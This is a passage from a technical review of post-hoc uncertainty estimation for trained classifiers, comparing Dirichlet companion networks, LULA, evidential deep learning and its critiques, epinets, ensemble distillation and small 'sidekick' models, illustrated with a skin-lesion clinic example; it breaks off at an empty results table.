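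One of the two post-hoc baselines was the whitebox companion of Chen and colleagues, which learns from right and wrong answers on held-out data. The other, stronger baseline was LULA, which Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) introduced in *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*. A Laplace approximation treats the trained weights as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution and takes its width from the curvature of the training loss, so a weight is more uncertain when changing it slightly has less effect on the loss. The variance of an output f is then ∇fᵀ Σ ∇f, where Σ is the inverse of the curvature matrix. The same formula leads to gradient norms.

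In a two-class problem with logit f and variance v, the approximate probability is

p = σ(f / √(1 + πv/8))

where σ is the two-class version of softmax and π is the usual constant. A logit of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 if the variance is zero, but only 0.79 if the variance is 10.

LULA adds hidden units to the network and sets their connections to the original units to zero, so the new units can't change the network's output. They do change the curvature and hence the variance. Training then adjusts their other weights to give low entropy on familiar images and high entropy on a set of outlier images, which the Dirichlet companion doesn't need.

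The AUROCs for CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Unfamiliar images | Base model, entropy | Whitebox | LULA | Companion, entropy | Companion, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.864 | 0.969 | 0.971 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.908 | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.890 | 0.988 |
| LSUN (classrooms) | 0.890 | 0.893 | 0.928 | 0.896 | 0.952 |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.900 | 0.894 | 0.981 |
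| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.859 | 0.964 | 0.977 | 0.959 | 1.000 |

Much of the gain depends on using mutual information as the score. With entropy instead, the companion does little better than the base model on classrooms and TinyImageNet, and worse on clothing.

The result for corrupted images is weaker evidence than the results in the other four rows, because Shen and colleagues made that test set with blurring, pixel shuffling and contrast changes, the same kinds of perturbation they used to decide when to stop training. The test uses different images, but it doesn't show whether the companion would detect a new kind of corruption.

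The gains varied more on CIFAR-100. Mutual information raised the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.943 on SVHN, but only from 0.801 to 0.819 on LSUN, where the standard deviation between runs was 0.047. On MNIST, most methods scored close to perfect, and LULA beat the companion on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) by 0.993 to 0.977. Shen and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as consistently ahead on AUROC.

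LULA also leads on area under the precision-recall curve in two of the CIFAR-100 tests, with 84% against 79% on clothing and 79% against 77% on classrooms. Shen and colleagues also compared the companion with methods that train the whole network for uncertainty. One of these, ALOE, uses extra training data and did better than the companion on a few tests, including TinyImageNet against CIFAR-10, where it reached 0.999. The companion therefore performs well on these benchmarks for the amount of training it needs, but it is not the best in every test.

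### Which parts of the design matter

Shen and colleagues also trained reduced versions of the companion on CIFAR-10. In the table, "ordinary loss" means the usual classification loss, which trains the companion to output only class probabilities.

| Version | Score | SVHN | Clothing | Classrooms | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's last layer, retrained with ordinary loss | Entropy | 0.930 | 0.902 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
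| Several layers, ordinary loss | Entropy | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.903 |
| Final layer only, Dirichlet | Mutual information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.912 | 0.888 |
| Several layers, Dirichlet | Mutual information | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.952 | 0.981 |
| Several layers, Dirichlet, 10% of the images | Mutual information | 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.954 | 0.972 |

The Dirichlet output helps only when the companion uses features from several layers. On SVHN, the Dirichlet version does slightly worse than a last layer retrained with the ordinary loss when it uses only the final layer, but much better when it uses several.

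Retraining just the last layer with the new stopping rule closes about half the gap between the base model and a perfect score on SVHN, but makes almost no difference on clothing. Shen and colleagues don't report a run of the full companion with ordinary early stopping, so it isn't clear how much of the companion's success depends on the stopping rule.

When the companion was trained on a random 10% of the training images, the score for mutual information fell by less than 0.01 on every test set. The score for entropy fell more, from 0.963 to 0.900 on SVHN, with a standard deviation of 0.071. The base model had still learned its features from the full dataset, so the result shows only that the companion can be trained on few images.

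Training is also fast. On one graphics card, five passes through the training data took 66.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 companion, and ten passes took 241.9 seconds for the CIFAR-100 companion. Shen and colleagues allow up to 50 passes, which at the same speed would take about 11 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 20 minutes for CIFAR-100. They say that training a whole network usually takes several hours.

In another experiment, Shen and colleagues replaced the final layers of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with a companion trained on its features to classify CIFAR-10 images. The companion was 86.6% accurate, compared with 65.0% for a retrained last layer, and its best AUROC for detecting clothing images as unfamiliar was 0.920, compared with 0.748. A companion with the same structure but the ordinary loss reached 86.3% accuracy, so the extra accuracy came from using several layers' features. That version's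 AUROC was 0.850, so the Dirichlet output improved the detection of unfamiliar images.

The gain was smaller on STL10, another dataset of everyday objects. The companion was 47.2% accurate, slightly below the retrained last layer's 48.1%, but its AUROC was higher, at 0.918 compared with 0.892. Entropy did as well on this dataset as any of the scores for model uncertainty.

### How well it detects errors

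Shen and colleagues' results for detecting misclassified images don't support MIT News's report that the method outperformed every baseline in each task. AUPR in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve with errors as the target.

| Method | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUPR, MNIST | AUPR, CIFAR-10 | AUPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, entropy | 0.967 | 0.921 | 0.872 | 37.4% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
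| LULA | 0.988 | 0.945 | 0.875 | 40.7% | 47.3% | 66.0% |
| Companion, top probability | 0.974 | 0.922 | 0.858 | 44.5% | 54.2% | 68.2% |

LULA has the highest AUROC on all three datasets, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. On CIFAR-100 the companion's AUROC is also 0.014 lower than that of the base model it is meant to improve on, a large difference compared with the standard deviation of 0.002 for each method. The companion leads on AUPR, but that lead is hard to interpret.

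Shen and colleagues score the companion on detecting errors in its own predicted labels and the base model on detecting errors in its own, so the two tests differ. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues generally against comparing AUROC or AUPR in this way, because each model gets different answers right and wrong. The tests on unfamiliar images don't have this problem, because a house number counts as unfamiliar for both models.

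AUPR is especially sensitive to this problem. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) points out that AUPR can rise because a model detects its errors better or because it makes more of them. Suppose a score flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct answers. If a classifier makes 600 errors in 10,000 cases, the score flags 480 errors and 940 correct answers, so 34% of the flagged cases are errors. If the classifier makes 1,000 errors, the score flags 800 errors and 900 correct answers, so 47% of the flagged cases are errors. The score is no better at telling errors from correct answers, and its AUROC may be unchanged.

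Shen and colleagues report the companion's accuracy only in the ResNet-50 experiments, so readers can't tell how much of the lead on AUPR comes from extra errors. Extra errors could also distort the stopping rule. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) notes that precision-recall scores for errors are typically highest at the start of training, when a classifier still makes many mistakes. A team that stopped training at the highest AUPR might end up with an inaccurate companion.

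A clinic that acts on the base model's diagnosis needs a different score. Let b be the base model's predicted class. The companion's estimate of the chance that this prediction is right is

s = α_b / α_0

and not the companion's own top probability. Suppose the base model diagnoses a mole while the companion outputs (18, 1, 1) for melanoma, mole and wart. The companion's top probability is 0.90, which looks reassuring, but that is its probability for melanoma. Its probability for mole is only 0.05, so a doctor should check the photograph. When the two models agree on the class, the two scores are the same.

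The clinic would then calculate AUROC from the base model's errors alone. This would also make the comparison with softmax fair, because both scores would be tested on the same errors. Shen and colleagues did not run this test, so their results don't show how well the companion detects the base model's errors. Their scores for unfamiliar images don't involve a predicted label, so they don't need to be recalculated.

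### Later tests of the method

Chun and colleagues tested the Dirichlet companion in 2026 as a baseline for their own method, and it did much worse than in the original paper. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, again with VGG-16, its AUROC was 0.802 with mutual information and 0.857 with top probability, compared with the 1.000 and 0.956 that Shen and colleagues had reported. Mutual information no longer did better than top probability, although its 95% confidence interval was wide, at ±0.097 over three runs.

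This was not an exact replication. Chun and colleagues trained the companion on 2,500 images that the base model hadn't seen, half as many as Shen and colleagues used in their run with 10% of the data. They also kept the version of the companion with the highest accuracy instead of using noisy copies to decide when to stop training. If that choice explains most of the gap, the companion's performance depends heavily on the stopping rule, and Shen and colleagues never measured that rule's effect separately. The smaller dataset may also have contributed to the gap.

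In this test, the companion was 87.1% accurate on CIFAR-10 and the base model was 90.7% accurate. The two must have disagreed on at least 3.6% of the images, so it matters which model's label the user acts on.

On ImageNet the companion's accuracy was only 2.5%, against 79.6% for the base model's labels, and Chun and colleagues couldn't raise it by adjusting the companion's design and training settings. The companion had about ten training images for each of a thousand classes, and more new parameters than any other method they compared. Yet its AUROC for detecting its own errors was 0.925, the highest of all the methods, so a user who chose by that score alone would have picked a companion that was almost always wrong. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was between 0.43 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance.

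The clinic would be in much the same position as Chun and colleagues, with a finished classifier and a modest number of its own labelled photographs. Learning seven diagnoses takes far fewer examples than learning a thousand classes, so the ImageNet failure may not recur. But the clinic shouldn't expect the near-perfect scores of the original experiments.

### Extensions that keep the base model's predictions

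Chun and colleagues' own method, the Evidential Transformation Network, avoids the problem of conflicting labels. It multiplies all the base model's logits z by one positive number A and converts them into Dirichlet parameters:

α_k = log(1 + exp(A · z_k)) + b

The constant b is the same for every class. As in temperature scaling, the predicted class never changes. A takes the place of 1/T, but a small network predicts a separate distribution of A for each image, and the method averages over 20 draws from that distribution.

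Chun and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.884 with mutual information for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN, compared with 0.802 for Shen and colleagues' companion. It reads only the base model's logits and last hidden layer, so some designs may not need features from several layers. The comparison somewhat favours Chun and colleagues' method, because they selected the best version of it by loss but the best version of the companion by accuracy.

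*Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies a similar idea to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. A two-layer companion takes the frozen network's features as input and predicts only the total evidence for each node. The method uses this total to build its Dirichlet parameters.

Comparing an input's internal features with those of the training data measures unfamiliarity more directly. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) do this by replacing simple functions inside the network, known as activation functions, with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Each Gaussian process's average equals the original function exactly, so the network's predictions stay the same, and its variance depends on nearby features stored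 from the training data. The variance then passes through the rest of the network in a single run. Bergna and colleagues report that the method matches or beats strong post-hoc alternatives on tasks including regression and language modelling. However, it requires features from the training set, which the clinic doesn't have.

Regression needs a different kind of companion because the base model predicts a quantity instead of class probabilities, so a Dirichlet distribution doesn't apply. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) proposes keeping the base model's prediction fixed and fitting the remaining parameters of the error distribution afterwards. If the errors follow a normal distribution, for example, a companion can learn the variance σ²(x) around the base model's prediction μ(x) by minimising

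½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

The best value of σ²(x) is the average squared error for inputs like x. If a model estimates the thickness of a melanoma as 1.0 mm and its squared error on similar photographs averages 0.04 mm², the companion should output a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. This approach doesn't require access to the base model's internal features, and it needs only a fraction of the data required to train a model from scratch. But as with other companions that learn from errors, training on cases used to train the base model would probably make the estimates of σ too low for new patients.

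## Testing whether the score measures lack of knowledge

A clinic can compare a predicted variance with the errors it later observes, but it can't check model uncertainty this way because it has no record of how much the classifier still had to learn about each photograph. Shen and colleagues evaluated their Dirichlet companion's mutual information by how well it detected unfamiliar images, but a score can detect unfamiliar images without measuring lack of knowledge.

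All six later joined J. Jon Ryu in writing a critique of methods like their own, *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024). In evidential deep learning, a single network outputs the parameters of a distribution over predictions, usually a Dirichlet distribution. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) says the approach gives reliable uncertainty estimates in one forward pass, and reports that most current discussions treat the basic method's estimates as model uncertainty. The critique counts the Dirichlet companion among the evidential methods.

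### What the training objective aims for

For a single labelled image, the companion's objective pulls its distribution towards a density proportional to π_y^(1/λ). The critique's central theorem extends this to images that look alike but have different labels. Let η_k(x) be the true probability of label k for input x. Averaging the objective over the labels replaces π_y^(1/λ) with the product of π_k^(η_k(x)/λ) over all classes. With a flat prior, that product is proportional to a Dirichlet density with parameters

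α_k(x) = 1 + η_k(x) / λ

Each parameter is the prior's value plus 1/λ times the true class probability. The true probabilities add up to one, so the total concentration is K + 1/λ for every input. This formula doesn't include the number of training images, and it assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum.

With ten classes and λ = 0.001, an image that is certainly a cat has the same target as before, 1,001 for cat and 1 for every other class. An image that is a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3 has a target of 701 for cat, 301 for dog and 1 for every other class. Both targets sum to 1,010 and have a mutual information of about 0.0038. These values would be the same with 5,000 training images as with five million.

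The constant 1/λ acts like a count of imagined examples. Estimating a class probability η by counting labels among N similar images gives an estimate with variance η(1 − η)/N. A Dirichlet distribution with total concentration α_0 and mean η has variance η(1 − η)/(α_0 + 1). A total concentration of 1,010 therefore corresponds to about the uncertainty that remains after seeing a thousand similar images, whether the training set held ten of them or a million.

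### Two consequences

Here, model uncertainty settles above zero as the training set grows, when it should shrink toward zero. Data uncertainty also depends on λ, which the developer chooses, rather than only on the images and their labels as it should. The table gives the values at the minimum for a perfectly clear image in a ten-class problem, where the true data uncertainty is zero.

| λ | Total concentration | Top probability | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
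|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.035 |
| 0.001 | 1,010 | 0.99 | 0.067 | 0.0038 |
| 0.0001 | 10,010 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.0004 |

The Dirichlet companion used λ = 0.1 for handwritten digits. With this value, the ideal output gives the correct digit a probability of only 0.55, even when the digit is unmistakable.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues looked for both effects in real image data. They trained several evidential models on training sets of increasing size and measured accuracy and average mutual information on held-out images. Accuracy rose while mutual information stayed almost constant. When they varied λ instead, the estimated data uncertainty changed with it. They found the same behaviour on artificial two-dimensional data.

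Their models included Belief Matching, which has the same objective as the Dirichlet companion, and several other methods. The critique proves that most of the objectives are equivalent, although they were derived differently. One came from variational inference, another from a general rule for updating beliefs, and a third from an explicit requirement that the distribution be sharp on familiar data. In each case, the network learns to match a target that its designers fixed in advance.

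### A detector of unfamiliar inputs

The same models often detect unfamiliar images well. On CIFAR-10, Belief Matching's mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.975 for house numbers and 0.936 for clothing. Shen, Ryu and colleagues explain this by comparing evidential models with energy-based detectors, which add up the exponentials of a classifier's logits and take the negative logarithm:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(g_k(x))

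Training lowers this "energy" for familiar inputs and raises it for examples of unfamiliar ones. In the Dirichlet companion, exp(g_k) is α_k, so the energy is −log α_0, where α_0 is the total of the α_k. A target total of 1,010 on familiar images is therefore a target energy of about −6.9. A companion that never trains on unfamiliar images has no target for them, so it can detect them only if its total happens to be lower on them than on familiar images.

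Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 generally improved detection on CIFAR-10, even though a smaller λ reflects no additional knowledge and only raises the target for familiar images. The second replaced the probabilistic objective with the squared error between the logarithms of the network's parameters and those of the target. Detection was about as good, so the probabilistic derivation seems to matter little to performance.

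On the two-dimensional data, Belief Matching could not separate regions with training examples from regions without them. Its success on photographs may therefore depend on the features that image networks learn.

### How far the result reaches the Dirichlet companion

The companion doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. It reads only the base model's features, it is small, and its training stops early.

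The argument also holds if the companion takes features as input instead of the image. The probability η_k then refers to all images with the same features, and a companion that reached the minimum would still give every familiar image a total of 1,010.

The companion's size matters more. A companion with a few small layers may be unable to output the same total for every image. Its totals can then vary, but the variation depends only on what the layers can represent.

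Early stopping ends training before the companion reaches the target. If its outputs start near zero, every parameter starts near 1 and the total near 10. Training then raises the total, probably faster for images whose features are common in the training set. A companion stopped partway could therefore carry some information about how common those features are. The level it reaches is still arbitrary, because the stopping point is chosen for the best separation from noisy copies.

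Shen and colleagues' original experiments don't show whether the score measures lack of knowledge. Training the companion on 10% of the images barely changed its AUROC, but AUROC depends only on how images rank against one another, so average mutual information could have risen tenfold without affecting it. The evidence from the critique is indirect but unfavourable, since its models' training was also stopped early, based on validation loss or accuracy, and their mutual information still stayed flat. The companion's score is therefore best treated as a detector until someone shows that it falls with more data.

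*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, takes a similar view. It uses its evidential objective as a heuristic and acknowledges that theory doesn't guarantee the right amount of uncertainty. An entropy penalty and early stopping keep the distribution from collapsing to a point.

### Earlier critiques

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman had raised the problem in 2022. According to *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024), Bengs and colleagues required that model uncertainty fall as the sample grows, and that the distribution over class probabilities shrink to a single point when the sample is unlimited. With λ = 0, the optimal distribution is already a point at any sample size, so model uncertainty is always zero. Bengs and colleagues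 also argued that a large λ prevents the distribution from ever becoming a point, and that a small λ prevents model uncertainty from falling steadily as the sample grows.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues found a mistake in the proofs for positive λ. The proofs take the differential entropy of a point distribution to be zero, but it is minus infinity. After correction, the claim about small λ no longer holds. The claim about large λ still holds in a stronger form, because no positive λ makes the distribution shrink to a point.

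In 2023, Bengs and colleagues asked whether a different loss could solve the problem. A proper scoring rule is a loss that a forecaster minimises by reporting what it believes. They argued that practically no such rule exists for distributions over class probabilities when the loss is computed only from labels. How often each label occurs depends only on the average class probabilities. The skin photographs with parameters (90, 5, 5) and (2.7, 0.15, 0.15) would both turn out to be melanomas 90% of the time, so no number of labels could show which distribution was right. Shen, Ryu and colleagues reply that this argument doesn't rule out methods that compare the companion's distribution with a target distribution instead of with labels.

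Jürgens and colleagues defined such a target, which they call the reference distribution. Suppose many training sets of the same size were drawn from the same population, and an ordinary classifier was trained on each. The reference distribution is the distribution of these classifiers' predictions for a photograph, and its spread shows how much the prediction depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. Jürgens and colleagues prove that evidential training doesn't generally recover this distribution.

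They also distinguish relative from absolute uses of a score. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only that they score higher than familiar ones. A clinic that wants to know whether another thousand photographs would help also needs the size of the score to be meaningful.

### Replies and repairs

*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defends the approach by reinterpreting the network's outputs as pseudo-counts that update a Bayesian prior. A full Bayesian treatment would also include uncertainty about the network's weights, but evidential learning fixes the weights at a single estimate. The paper therefore calls what remains "distributional uncertainty" and acknowledges that it doesn't go to zero with unlimited data. This interpretation makes the method more coherent, but a clinic still can't use the score to judge whether it needs more photographs.

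Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) address a different problem in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*. Many evidential networks learn almost nothing from an image for which they currently output no evidence, because the gradient there is close to zero. One such model was about 36% accurate on CIFAR-100, nearly 40 percentage points below an ordinary classifier. They add a penalty that keeps the gradient from vanishing. They describe the work as orthogonal to the critiques, and it does not affect the theorem.

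*Courtroom Analogy* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) replaces the single Dirichlet distribution with a weighted mixture that has one component per class. Its model uncertainty comes partly from doubt within the components and partly from disagreement between them. The mixture can describe conflicting evidence that a single Dirichlet can't, such as when an image is clearly either a cat or a dog. But a more expressive distribution doesn't by itself answer Bengs and colleagues' objection that labels reveal only the distribution's average.

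### A two-part test

A developer can use the theorem's two consequences to test any companion model that is meant to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

1. Set aside a fixed test set of familiar images. Train the companion on nested random subsets of the rest, for instance 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, with λ and all other settings unchanged.
2. Record accuracy and average model uncertainty on the test set for each size, over several random draws. Model uncertainty should clearly fall. For estimates based on counting, it would halve whenever the data doubled.
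3. Go back to the full training set and train with λ at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Average data uncertainty should stay roughly the same.

The first part keeps λ fixed because setting 1/λ to the number of training images would make model uncertainty fall by construction, for common and rare images alike. A stricter version adds images of only one kind. If the clinic adds photographs of dark skin, model uncertainty should fall for dark skin and change little for other images.

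If the developer retrains only the companion on each subset, the base model's features still come from the full dataset, so a falling score shows only that the companion has learned more. To test the base model's own lack of knowledge, the developer has to retrain both models on every subset. Retraining the companion takes minutes, but retraining the base model requires the vendor's data and several full training runs.

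*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tests the separation another way, by replacing between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random. This label noise should raise data uncertainty. The paper then divides the percentage rise in model uncertainty by the percentage rise in data uncertainty. A ratio of 0 means the two are fully separate, 1 means they rise by the same percentage, and anything above 0.3 counts as substantial contamination. For example, if data uncertainty rises by 50% and model uncertainty by 20%, the ratio is 0.4.

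A companion with a constant total concentration would do very well on the noise test without measuring lack of knowledge. From the certain cat image to the cat-or-dog image above, data uncertainty rises from 0.067 to 0.665, while model uncertainty rises by about 2%. The noise test is therefore useful only for companions that have already passed the test with growing subsets.

Methods that do represent uncertainty about weights can also have trouble with label noise. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared several Bayesian networks under changing label noise. The results were nearly identical on clothing images and CIFAR-10 but varied much more between networks, so a developer has to test the particular method rather than rely on results for a related one.

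### Distilling many models into one

A single set of weights can't show how predictions would vary with the training data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues conclude that a faithful uncertainty estimate needs several models produced by a random procedure, and propose training a Dirichlet network to imitate them with less computation. This approach relies on the models coming to agree on familiar inputs as data accumulate, while still disagreeing on unfamiliar ones.

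Distillation means training one network to reproduce the outputs of others. Ordinary distillation copies an ensemble's average prediction, and as *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking* (2021) points out, the information about disagreement is then lost. The method in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* keeps it. If p_j(x_i) is the list of probabilities that model j gives for image i, the new network learns to maximise

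Σ_i Σ_j log Dir(p_j(x_i); α(x_i))

This fits a Dirichlet distribution to all the predictions for each image. Suppose the models' probabilities for melanoma average 0.90. If their standard deviation is 0.03, the matching total concentration is 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.03² − 1, or about 100. If the standard deviation is 0.15, the total is 3. The two skin photographs with identical averages had these same totals, but here the difference comes from how much real models disagree.

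The models can differ in their random starting points, as in an ensemble, or in which units dropout switches off. Shen, Ryu and colleagues add a version based on the bootstrap, which estimates variability by resampling the data. They train 100 classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training images, and distil them into one network. This is close to the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, but it uses subsets of one dataset instead of new datasets. The resulting model uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, so bootstrap distillation passes the part of the test that the other evidential methods failed.

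The gain in detecting unfamiliar images was less consistent. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC of mutual information over four unfamiliar datasets was 0.949 for bootstrap distillation, 0.943 for Belief Matching, 0.933 for ensemble distillation and 0.878 for dropout distillation. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.757 for ensemble distillation, 0.706 for Belief Matching and 0.588 for dropout distillation. A score that measures lack of knowledge is therefore not necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar images, and generating the models by dropout is a poor way to save compute.

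A hundred runs on 80% of the data take about as much computation as 80 full training runs. Using fewer models reduces the computation but also worsens detection performance, especially on CIFAR-100. After distillation, each answer again takes one pass.

The clinic could apply the idea on a smaller scale by training many small companions on random subsets of its own labelled photographs, then distilling those companions. Training 100 companions would take about an hour and a half at the speed Shen and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10. But the companions would all share the base model's features. If those features leave out a detail that distinguishes two diseases, the companions can all make the same mistake.

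### The epinet

An epinet produces varied predictions without training a hundred separate models. Osband and colleagues introduced it in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) as a small network that a developer can add to an existing one, including one that has already finished training. Its inputs are features φ(x) from the base model and a list of random numbers z, called the epistemic index, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The epinet's output σ is added to the base model's logits μ:

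f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(φ(x), z)

Each value of z gives a different prediction, and the spread of these predictions is the model uncertainty. Training the epinet doesn't alter the features, because no gradient flows back through φ.

The epinet has a part that learns and a "prior network" with fixed random weights. The prior network makes predictions vary with the index z from the start. Training pushes the prediction for every z towards the correct labels, so the learning part learns to cancel the variation wherever there are enough examples. Suppose the base model's logit for melanoma is 2, and the prior network adds 1 for one index and subtracts 1 for another. Near the training data, the learning part offsets both changes, and both indices give a probability of 0.88. Far from the data, it may offset neither, which leaves logits of 3 and 1 and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.73.

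The data therefore shrinks the epinet's spread, whereas λ sets the target in the Dirichlet companion. The spread on unfamiliar inputs still depends on how much variation the designer builds into the prior network, so an epinet should also go through the growing-subset test. The prior network's design also determines which details of an input the epinet can respond to. In *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), the prior network takes the input directly, so it can respond to details missing from the base model's features.

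*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) gives an idea of how much computation epinets add. It added them to four frozen ResNet image classifiers with 50 to 200 layers. The epinets were several orders of magnitude smaller than the classifiers. Each prediction averaged over 1,000 random indices, but the classifier ran only once per image because the index affects only the epinet.

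*Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022) later applied epinets to language models. *E-PINNs* (2025) applied them to networks that solve physical equations, and called the epinet a "companion neural network". The clinic could train an epinet on its own labelled photographs if the vendor gives it access to the classifier's features.

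## Using a second, smaller model as the companion

A clinic that can't access its classifier's internal features can still run a second network on the same photographs. *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025) pairs a large image classifier with a "sidekick" network that needs only a fraction of the computation and is usually less accurate.

### A weighted average of two classifiers

Both networks start as pretrained models that anyone can download. The developer fine-tunes each one separately, which means continuing its training on labelled images for the task. For an image x, the pair then adds the two lists of logits, each multiplied by its own weight:

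f_duo(x) = T_large · f_large(x) + T_small · f_small(x)

Softmax turns the result into probabilities, and the highest probability is the confidence score. Zhou and colleagues call the weights temperatures, but the weights multiply the logits, whereas temperature scaling divides them.

Suppose the large classifier gives two photographs the same logits: 3 for mole, 1 for melanoma and 0 for wart. Its confidence in "mole" is 0.84 for both. The smaller model's logits, in the same order, are (2, 0, 0) for the first photograph and (0, 2, 0) for the second, so it favours melanoma in the second. If we add the two models' logits with weights of 0.8 for the large model and 0.4 for the smaller one, the combined prediction is still "mole" for both photographs, but its confidence is 0.88 for the first and 0.65 for the second.

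The two weights minimise the negative log-likelihood on labelled validation images, the same ones the developer used to choose the training settings. Fitting them takes seconds because there are only two and both models' outputs are already saved. The validation set had about 4,600 images for Caltech 256, a collection of everyday objects, and 7,315 for iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs from automatic cameras. If the sidekick is useless, the fit can set its weight to zero and leave the large model as it was.

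If a vendor returns only probabilities, the clinic could still use this method by taking their logarithms in place of the logits, as with temperature scaling. Getting training data for the sidekick would be harder, since the clinic would have to label its own images. Zhou and colleagues had about 21,000 training images for Caltech 256.

### Results on five test sets

Zhou and colleagues tested four large classifiers with sidekicks of many sizes. They used ImageNet, Caltech 256, iWildCam and two test sets with a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on. These two sets were ImageNet V2, a later collection of photographs of the same classes, and iWildCam images from cameras at new locations.

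On ImageNet, for example, a network with 89 million parameters and 84.1% accuracy can be paired with a companion that has 9 million parameters and 79.7% accuracy. The companion adds about 11% to the computation per image. Zhou and colleagues report that 10–20% more computation improves accuracy, uncertainty estimates and selective classification by up to 10–15%. Their summary plot shows improvement as a share of the distance to a perfect score, so a 10% gain would raise an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91.

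The gains differ by measure:

- **Accuracy.** The smallest sidekicks brought no benefit and sometimes a slight loss. Pairs improved consistently once the sidekick added about 10% to the computation.
- **Ranking.** AUROC for detecting errors was higher than the large model's in almost every case, even with sidekicks that added almost no computation. Larger sidekicks did not reliably raise it further.
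- **Calibration.** ECE hardly changed, because Zhou and colleagues had already applied temperature scaling to the large models.
- **Selective classification.** Here the model answers only when its confidence is high enough, and coverage is the share of cases it answers. The pairs had a lower average error rate across coverage levels. They could also answer more cases while keeping 98% of the answers correct.

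A pair can change the large model's answer, which a companion in the strict sense doesn't do. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested a version that keeps the large model's predicted class and takes only the probability of that class from the pair. This raised AUROC by about as much as the full pair did. Unlike in Shen and colleagues' tests of the Dirichlet companion, the AUROCs with and without the small model are computed on the same set of errors, so the gain must come from better ranking.

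A sidekick's main advantage over an ensemble is that it adds less computation. Even an ensemble of two full-sized networks doubles the computation needed for one. Zhou and colleagues accept that ensembles may achieve the same improvements, so their results don't show that a sidekick is as good as a second large network.

Fine-tuning weakens the case for ensembles, however, because copies that start from the same pretrained network tend to end up with similar weights and so disagree less than networks trained from scratch. A sidekick with a different architecture avoids this problem. It also improved a "model soup", a single network whose weights are the average of several fine-tuned copies.

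### Why a less accurate model can help

Suppose the clinic's classifier misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 photographs, a small companion misdiagnoses 200, and the two give the same wrong diagnosis whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the companion misdiagnoses 20% of the photographs the classifier gets wrong (20 of 100) and 20% of those the classifier gets right (180 of 900).

The two models disagree on 260 photographs. The classifier is wrong on 80 of these and right on the other 180, which are false alarms. Its error rate is 31% where the models disagree, 2.7% where they agree and 10% overall. A doctor who reviewed the 260 disagreements would find 80 errors, compared with about 26 in a random sample of the same size.

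The companion's diagnosis would still be a poor replacement for the classifier's, because when they disagree, the classifier is right 180 times and the companion 80 times. This explains why Zhou and colleagues found that weighting both models equally could make a very unequal pair significantly less accurate than the large model alone. When the companion was very small, the fitted weights favoured the large model by up to seven to one.

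A second model can't help if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The fitted weights could also be wrong for images unlike those in the validation set, although the pairs still improved on both test sets with a distribution shift. Zhou and colleagues tested only image classification, so the gains may not hold for regression or language tasks.

### When the base model hides its probabilities

If a service returns only an answer, the user has no logits to average. This was true of the strongest language models in November 2023, when Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) proposed using another model's confidence in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*. They took the answer from GPT-4 and the confidence score from Llama 2, an open model whose probabilities anyone can read. The score is the probability that Llama 2 gives to its own answer, regardless of GPT-4's answer.

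They compared this surrogate with asking the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, using up to 250 questions from each of twelve multiple-choice question sets. The table gives AUROC averaged over the sets. The mixture is a weighted average of the stated confidence and the surrogate's probability.

| Model that answers | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Surrogate | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
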